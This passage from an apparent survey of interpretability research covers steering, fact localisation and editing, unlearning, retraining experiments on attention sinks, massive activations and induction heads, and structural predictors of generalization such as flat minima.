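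Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was either the same as the best range for detection or further toward the mean difference. This count somewhat overstates the evidence, because it allows ties and because results from different layers of one model are not independent. But at the main layer, the two ranges did not overlap in any of the six combinations of model and concept, with either set of texts. The study measured changes in how strongly a model favored true answers or positive words, which may not change the answer it gives.

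Steering along the mean difference can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two perfectly. But steering along the mean difference made the model refuse *less* often and invent more answers, perhaps because the direction also captured differences in how the prompts were built. One SAE feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change how often the model refused.

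A direction built from the output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" did better, cutting invented answers from about 70% to 40%. It was still about 83° from the direction for refusal words. Rotating it by 15° toward the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a harder set of fabricated facts, and the model wrongly refused only 1.8% of questions about real things.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that the best direction for telling two behaviors apart was not the best for controlling them. The direction that best separated answers following the developer from answers following the user raised genuine compliance only to 15.6%. The average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%, although none of the four did well alone.

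### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, account for such failures by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by P, the total probability of the next tokens that belong to it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting changes in the logits. A small push v then changes P by

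$$\Delta P \approx \sigma(Jv) \times \sigma(r) \times \mathrm{corr}(Jv, r)$$

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- *Capacity*, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. Many changes to an activation have almost no effect on later layers.
- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It depends on the prompt and the concept but not on the direction, and it is small when the concept is either very unlikely or almost certain already.
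- *Alignment*, the correlation, is how far the push favors the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

For example, suppose a push raises the logit of every refusal token by 0.1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. Alignment is 1, capacity is 0.1 × √(P(1 − P)), and the product is 0.1 × P(1 − P). The push raises a refusal probability of 10% by about 0.9 percentage points, but raises one of 0.1% by only about 0.01 points.

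Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered along mean differences and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Some pattern like this was bound to appear, because the effect of a small push is by definition the product of the three factors.

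In a given context, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions. The direction that best promoted a concept also changed with the context. When the best direction from one context was used in another, it had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for that second context. A fixed v therefore can't be the best choice for promoting a concept in every context, even if it detects the concept in all of them.

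The effect of a push also depends on the token where it is applied. Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed the model toward "green" at different tokens. The last token had the highest capacity, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect on the answer.

They used the account to improve probes for steering. A "causal probe" is a linear probe restricted to high-capacity directions, 128 of them in the main comparison. Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, on a score that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%. So ordinary probes had relied partly on directions that help detect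 a concept but barely affect the output. However, causal probes often only matched the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Research on editing facts had run into the same problem a few years earlier. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time. On average, restoring MLP activations in early to middle layers recovered the answer best. They also developed ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix in one of these layers to give the model a new "fact". ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model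 stores facts.

But the averages hid large differences between facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that many appeared to be stored outside the layers that editors usually change. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at a layer where its own tracing effect is large. For each fact and layer, they compared the share of the lost probability that restoring the layer recovered with the success of a ROME edit there:

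$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edit success is measured from the probability the model gives to the new, false answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the edited layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

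ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most, though still very little, in a task designed to resemble it, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise.

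Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because information builds up gradually in the residual stream. Many layers could then store a given fact, though only some happen to. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Their more general explanation is that tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, which is different from finding the weights where an edit would best change the answer.

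Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but argue that a better way of locating facts helps. They suspected that methods based on the final answer favor components that extract a fact and put it into words, so changing those components would leave the fact itself in place. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they instead chose the layers where probes became much better at reading the sport, which suggests that these layers look it up. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the number of trained parameters the same for each selection method.

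To check whether the old facts were gone, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of those facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The comparison was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to recover regardless of which components were edited. The result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who used a different method to locate facts and measured whether an edit works immediately, not whether it lasts.

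Neither study could check whether its locations were correct. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made that check possible in *LACUNA* by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied several methods for removing knowledge and scored how accurately each one targeted the right weights, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

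For email addresses in the smaller model, the most effective existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the right locations. But it scored 0.515 for location, compared with 0.915 for the simple method, and more of the addresses it had suppressed resurfaced after further training on other people's details. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, the two methods resisted this attack equally well. So developers can suppress a fact without finding where it is stored, but knowing the location can make the removal last. It is uncertain how much this would help with an ordinary model, since normal training does not confine a fact to 5% of the weights.

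### Replicating sparse autoencoder steering

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that amplifying a single SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as the well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge, changed the model's output to match the feature's concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) replicated the basic result on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. One coffee feature was active on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying or suppressing it had the expected effect, but other features were less predictable.

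| Description of the feature | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at strength 2 |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea at 6, faulty grammar at 8 |
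| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Sometimes the problem was the feature's description. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature gave good control over a string of letters rather than the concept in its label. Two other features in different layers had the same label, but all three behaved differently.

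Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and used one fixed random seed, so they show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. Some of the odd results may also have little to do with the feature, since a random change of the same size to the model's activations might turn baseball into soccer too.

### When control works

Galeone and colleagues report almost perfect control in one case. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wraps it in marks that set off code from ordinary text. The researchers subtracted the output-weight direction for these marks from the one for an opening brace. Adding the result in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer to a set of simple arithmetic questions, and the answers remained correct and valid. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

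This case differs from the failures with invented places in three ways. First, the researchers built the direction from the output weights so that it would favor one token over the other, and they added it near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change its effect. Second, the behavior depends on a single choice of token. Third, the model could already produce the alternative, since it writes clean JSON whenever the prompt forbids the marks.

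The last condition also fits Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with abstention. Pushing the model toward "unknown" worked much better on uncertain errors, where the model seldom repeated its wrong answer when asked again. On confident errors, abstentions rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The push rarely produced a correct answer, even to questions that the model sometimes got right.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the one that controls it doesn't predict whether attempts to control the behavior will succeed. Even for JSON, a direction computed from the activations of wrapped and unwrapped answers was nearly at right angles to the one that worked. The successes generally come from directions chosen for their effect on the output, and the failures from directions chosen because they track a concept well. But the successes also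 came from easier tests. The JSON experiment used 32 similar questions, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered only four kinds of conflict, in two arrangements each. Steering had little effect in two of those eight combinations.

Even reliable control is weak evidence about how a model represents a concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features and checked whether the feature matching each concept was among the top 20. Across four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, it was there at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behavior were nearly at right angles to the matching features. The SAE features may not capture how the model represents these concepts, or the vectors may act through dormant pathways.

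## Retraining a model with and without the structure

Ablation, patching and steering all change a model that has finished training. They can show that the finished model depends on a structure, but not that it had to develop that structure. The other components adapted to the structure during training, so removing it afterward may cause damage that would not occur in a network trained without it. Conversely, if a model needs a structure only while it is learning, ablating that structure in the finished model will have no effect.

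To avoid both mistakes, researchers can train matched models with and without the structure and compare their behavior.

### Designing the comparison

The experiment has four steps:

1. Change one training choice that should add, remove, strengthen or weaken the structure. This could be part of the architecture, the training data, or the loss (the quantity that training minimizes).
2. Keep everything else the same, including the amount of data and computation.
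3. Check that the structure really changed.
4. Measure the behavior in every model.

If C is the training choice and Y is the behavior, the experiment estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(C = \text{changed})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(C = \text{usual})]$$

The difference in behavior between the two models is the effect of the training choice. It equals the effect of the structure only if the choice affects the behavior solely through the structure. This condition is hard to satisfy because most changes to training have side effects. A new type of layer may need a different learning rate (the size of each training step), and extra training data of one kind displaces data of another. If the behavior remains without the structure, the structure was not necessary for it, at least in a model with that change. If the behavior gets worse, the cause could be either the missing structure or a side effect.

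The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train on 100 billion tokens. Each additional setting or repeat requires about the same number again.

Repeats matter because two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds produce different models. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026) looked for the largest activations in three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed. The top three channels (single entries of the residual stream) were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. So if someone trains one model with a new setting and channel 357 is no longer unusual, a new seed alone could be the cause.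 A better measure would not depend on the channel. One example is the size of the largest activation anywhere, averaged over several seeds.

Branching from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model, takes less compute. McClendon and colleagues continued training from such a copy with and without weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The median size of the activations kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The branches have the same history up to the split, so differences between seeds matter less, but the comparison can't show what the change would have done earlier in training.

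### Class-selective neurons

Researchers were using this design on image classifiers before they applied it to large language models. Many neurons in these networks respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, than to others. It was tempting to treat these neurons as the explanation of how a network recognizes dogs, but ablation studies disagreed about whether they matter. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead controlled how selective the neurons became during training. They scored each neuron by

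$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

where μ_max is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_other is its mean for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5. They then added the average score to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

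A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each value of α.

On a dataset of small photographs, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in ordinary networks, and it became clearly worse only below 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the highest strength. In a second type of network, on another dataset, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

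The networks could have satisfied the penalty by spreading the same selectivity across combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and found that these had become less selective too.

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that selectivity also affected how well networks handled distorted images. Networks with less selective neurons coped better with naturalistic distortions but worse with adversarial ones, which an attacker designs to fool the network.

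These results did not explain why networks develop selective neurons at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked a larger classifier over 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply in the first epoch, then mostly fell back. After training, removing the most selective neurons from these layers did less damage than removing random ones.

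They then penalized selectivity in those layers, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the beginning reduced accuracy throughout training, but the same penalty starting at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5 made little difference. Selective neurons may therefore help a network early in training and then become largely unnecessary, which ablating the finished network could not have revealed. Alternatively, a large extra term in the loss might disrupt the first epoch whatever it penalizes. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also hurt accuracy, which fits either explanation.

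### Massive activations and attention sinks

A more recent example involves massive activations, which are huge values in a few channels at a few tokens, and attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that many heads attend to. The two usually occur together in language models and usually involve the first token in a text, and sometimes punctuation marks.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that capping massive activations after training often leaves a model producing near-random output. These findings suggest that massive activations are vital.

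Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, began by working out how the two are connected in trained Llama and Qwen models:

1. In an early layer, an MLP writes enormous values into a few channels at the first token. It acts as an amplifier for one direction, and its output grows with the square of the input's position along that direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same fixed way in every text and pushes it toward this direction. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.
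2. The values remain in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.
3. Between these layers, each attention part or MLP normalizes its input before using it, which makes the affected tokens look almost identical.
4. Many attention heads learn to attend to this nearly constant input.

The third step depends on the rescaling that transformers apply to an activation h with d entries:

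$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

For example, normalization turns the activations (1000, 1, −2, 1) and (1000, −3, 1, 2) into about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). The huge first entry determines the length ‖h‖, so dividing by the length almost erases the differences between the two activations' other entries.

A constant input is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. In that case, the head can attend to a sink, whose vector is close to zero, and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

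### Training models without massive activations

This mechanism describes models that already have both oddities, so it doesn't show that sinks require massive activations. To test whether they do, Sun and colleagues trained about 40 versions of a Llama-style model, most on 100 billion tokens. The baseline has 7 billion parameters, and each experiment varied one aspect of the design or training.

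They measured perplexity, the sink ratio and the largest activation. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention, averaged over all positions.

Since normalization links the two oddities, they tried three alternatives to the usual arrangement.

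| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: before each attention part and MLP | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich: before and after each one | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, but normalizing only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization limits how much each part of the model can add to the residual stream, which prevents enormous values from building up. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with an S-shaped function, γ·tanh(αx) + β, applied to each entry separately. A huge entry then can't shrink the others, so the third step of the mechanism cannot happen.

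Attention sinks survived in all three cases, so they do not depend on massive activations of the usual size. DynamicTanh gives the strongest evidence, because the largest activation fell by 96% while sinks became more common. The first sandwich model is less conclusive, because its value of 520 may still count as massive. A common definition, which McClendon and colleagues quote, requires a massive activation to exceed 100 and to be at least 1,000 times the median. The value meets the first condition, but Sun and colleagues do not report the median needed to check the second.

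The reverse also happened. When only predictions from the 1,024th token onward counted toward the loss, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% but the largest activation rose to 38,470, and perplexity was still 10.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with predictions that depend on nearby text. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text, so its sink ratio might be different on longer texts.

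Another of their comparisons showed that models can develop large activations without SwiGLU, the type of MLP to which they had traced massive activations in trained models. Activations peaked at 3,369 in models trained with an older type of MLP. They also grew large in models with a single linear layer in place of the MLP (688) or with no MLPs at all (637), where the values built up gradually over several layers. SwiGLU does produce the massive activations in today's models, so studying only those models could wrongly suggest that large activations depend on it.

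### Replacing what a sink does

If sinks let a head contribute nothing, a model with another way to switch its heads off should not need them. Sun and colleagues tested this with gates, which multiply a head's output by a number. When the model computed that number from the current activation, with one gate per head, the sink ratio dropped to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. When the number did not depend on the current activation, the sink ratio was still 31–44%. This supports the account, because the gates that worked were the ones that could do what a sink does.

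The gated models have hardly any sinks but predict text just as well as the ungated ones, so the correlation between sinks and performance in the ungated models would have been misleading on its own. In those models, as the learning rate rose from 0.000075 to 0.0006, perplexity improved from 11.8 to 10.0 and the sink ratio rose from 18.6% to 51.5%. Doubling the training data improved perplexity to 9.5 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%.

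These comparisons use one reported value per setting, with no estimate of variation between seeds. The drop from 3,818 to 153 is probably not due to chance, but a difference of 0.1 or even 0.3 in perplexity could be. Perplexity is also the only behavior measured, and because it averages over all tokens, it could hide the loss of an ability that matters for only a few of them. Nobody tested whether these models differ in learning from examples, resisting adversarial prompts or refusing harmful requests after safety training. The class-selectivity experiments are a reason for caution, since a change that barely affected accuracy still altered robustness.

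### Conflicting results on normalization

Qiu and colleagues found less favorable results for DynamicTanh. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, using a learning rate of 0.0043 for the standard design. With DynamicTanh, training became unstable at every rate they tried except the lowest, 0.0005. At that rate, the final loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for the standard design (a perplexity of about 9.2 compared with 7.1).

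Sun and colleagues had used a rate of 0.0003 for both designs. Keeping the rate fixed isolates a single change, but it favors whichever design suits that rate better. The choice of rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their standard model never did better than 10.0 at any of the five rates they tried, which only matches DynamicTanh. The two studies also differ in model size and other details, and no experiment has yet shown which difference is responsible.

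Qiu and colleagues also tried capping large activations throughout training, without changing the normalization. Activations normally peaked at about 6,000. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss by only 0.006, but a cap of 100 made training fail. When they added gates both to the attention heads and after each normalization step, the peak fell to 430 and the loss improved slightly, to 1.951.

They argue that the huge values let a model scale down the rest of an activation. Normalization divides the whole activation by its length, so making one entry very large shrinks all the others. Gates do this scaling directly. Capping the values removes the model's means of scaling without replacing it, which would explain why it does more harm. Adding gates to the DynamicTanh model brought its loss down to 1.969, close to that of the standard model. So whether a model needs massive activations depends on whether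 it has another way to do this scaling.

Massive activations may also have a role only during training. McClendon and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues on gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there. Because of normalization, doubling the overall size of the token's activation roughly halves its gradient. Chen and colleagues reduced these gradients in another way, and the resulting models had sinks but no massive activations. This agrees with the DynamicTanh result but comes from a different intervention, so the same side effect is unlikely to explain both.

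### Strengthening induction heads

Researchers can also try to strengthen a structure. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried this with induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If these heads drive in-context learning, training data that strengthens them should make models better at learning from examples in the prompt.

The researchers mixed short snippets into natural training text, each a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same run again. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got snippets whose second half was reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, with three seeds per setting.

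The table gives average accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or picking the first item in a list, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Training data | 0.13B parameters | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With repeated snippets | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed snippets | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

The snippets did not reliably help at any model size, and they clearly hurt at 1 billion parameters. On 14 standard benchmarks, the average scores of models with and without snippets differed by less than one percentage point.

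The implications for induction heads depend on whether the snippets strengthened them. They did at the two smaller sizes, where induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier with the snippets and were slightly more numerous. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads, contrary to Sabry and Belz's description of the snippets as reliably increasing induction activity. So the drop from 20.0% to about 15% is no evidence against induction heads, since the model with the strongest ones also did best. The smaller models are a fairer test, and stronger induction heads brought them no consistent benefit. But with accuracies of only 4–10%, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

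Sabry and Belz also ablated the finished models, removing either the strongest induction head in each layer or, for comparison, one random head per layer. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of each model's own score, with induction heads first and random heads second.

| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
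| With repeated snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With both | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Removing induction heads always did more harm than removing random ones, and the models trained only on natural text lost the most. Sabry and Belz infer that the repeated snippets produced redundant induction heads, which show the expected attention pattern but aren't needed by the model. The smallest models provide little support for this, since their 17% gain from removing random heads is only about one percentage point and is probably noise. The contrast is clearer at 1 billion parameters, where removing induction heads lowered the natural-text model's score by 3.9 percentage points and that of the model also trained on repeated snippets by 2.2.

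The snippets also replaced natural text, which could explain the lower scores even if induction heads played no part. At every size, the models trained with snippets had higher perplexity on ordinary text (14.9 against 14.1 for the largest). The reversed snippets are a partial control, since they replaced just as much text but produced almost no heads that copy backward. Scores fell by similar amounts with either kind of snippet, which suggests that the missing text was at least part of the problem. Snippets of random tokens with no repetition would be a cleaner control, because they would replace as much text without giving the model anything to copy.

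## Predicting behavior from structure without an intervention

Most of the tests so far involved changing a model. But a company choosing between two finished models may only want to know which is more likely to misbehave, and a structure can help predict this even if it doesn't cause the misbehavior. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from genetics. Studies have linked red hair to a weaker response to some painkillers, so a doctor can treat hair color as a warning, even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change the response.

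They add that interventions can mislead too. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, which suppresses tumors. Cells with a defective p53 response are more likely to survive the procedure, so a researcher may unknowingly study unusual cells.

### Changed and unchanged conditions

In the first section's worked example of 100 models, structure S had no effect on behavior, but it was much more common in models with long safety training, which did improve behavior. The correlation could therefore help predict which of these models behaved better, but not how a model's behavior would change if S were added or removed.

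| Situation | Share of models with S that behave well |
|---|---|
| New models come from the same population | 82% |
| Developers add S to every model | 50% |
| Nobody touches S, but only 10% of models now get long training | 50% |

S predicts behavior very well in the first situation but is useless in the second, because every model has it. In the third, S is still informative, since only 11% of models without it behave well, but relying on the old figure of 82% would give badly wrong predictions. So a prediction can fail even if nobody changes the structure, because its accuracy also depends on whatever links the structure to the behavior.

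### Predicting which rule a transformer has learned

Li and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 270 small transformers with one to three layers. They trained the models to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using data that fit two different rules:

- *Equal count:* a valid string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- *Nesting:* in addition, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

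Every training string satisfied either both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))". A string like "())(" distinguishes the rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. The researchers used 1,000 such strings to find out which rule each model had learned.

Every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but the models differed on the new ones. Sixty-six accepted all the new strings, as the equal-count rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged the new strings, but not the familiar ones, by their first symbol alone.

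To predict these differences, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of each familiar string. Some heads gave every position where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones either more attention or less attention than any other position. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

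No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned to nest. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head, so looking for the head would miss the other 32%.

This could reflect the training settings, because depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule a model learned. Li and colleagues therefore compared several predictors on held-out models. Given one random model that nests and one that does not, the scores below are the probability that a predictor ranks the nesting model higher, so 0.5 is chance.

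| Predictor | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For new models trained with familiar settings, the settings were the best predictor of behavior. The attention patterns were more useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, though only six combinations could be scored, because the others did not contain both kinds of model.

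### Did the models use these heads?

Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the new strings depended on the type of hierarchical head. *Violation-detecting* heads always put more attention on positions with too many closing parentheses. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the string also ends at such a position, which none of the new strings do. Spreading attention evenly made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, and models with sign-matching heads follow it more. Sign-matching heads thus predicted use of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

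However, this comparison grouped heads by their behavior on the new strings, while the predictions relied on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favored violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The pattern they used for prediction may therefore be closer to the mechanism than the contrast between the two types suggests.

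A second task gives a cleaner example of a structure that predicts behavior without an apparent causal role in it. Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" On the training sentences, moving the *first* auxiliary worked equally well. Fifty-nine models had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. Based on the reported figures, about 76% of these models generalized correctly, compared with about 40% of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point. Backup heads could have compensated for the ablation and hidden a larger causal role, but the presence of the original head predicts generalization either way.

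### Flat minima

Researchers have spent much longer looking for structures that predict generalization, which is how well a network handles data it was not trained on. The best-known candidate is flatness. Training adjusts a network's weights until the loss is near a minimum. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. One argument for flatness is that the weights at a flat minimum can be described with less precision, so the network is in a sense simpler and should overfit less.

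Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, discuss several definitions. One takes the largest increase in the loss L within a distance ε of the final weights θ:

$$\text{sharpness} \propto \frac{\max_{\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \left(L(\theta') - L(\theta)\right)}{1 + L(\theta)}$$

They showed that this quantity can change while the network's behavior stays exactly the same. Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is b·max(0, ax). With a = b = 1, it returns any positive input unchanged and turns negative inputs into 0. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it does the same. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1, so both versions have zero error, and then add 0.1 to b:

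| Weights | Output before | Output after | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second version is far more sensitive to the same change. Dinh and colleagues proved that, in larger networks built from such units, rescaling can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. So sharpness in this sense cannot be what makes a network generalize badly.

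Sharpness could still be a useful *sign* of bad generalization, since ordinary training does not rescale weights in this way. There are also measures that rescaling does not affect. Adaptive sharpness, for instance, is measured by changing each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, raising b by 10% gives an output of 1.1 in both versions. But *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another such measure, calls invariance to rescaling necessary but not sufficient for a strong correlation with generalization.

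### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. Their main analysis covered 2,187 combinations of seven training choices, such as depth and batch size, with three options for each. They stopped training each model at about the same loss, because otherwise the training loss would have predicted generalization.

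Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A training choice can raise this score by affecting both the measure and generalization. For example, a measure that tracked only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice and averaged the results. On this second score, Ψ, the same measure would get 0.11.

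| Measure | All pairs (τ) | One choice changed (Ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm (combined size of the weights along all paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
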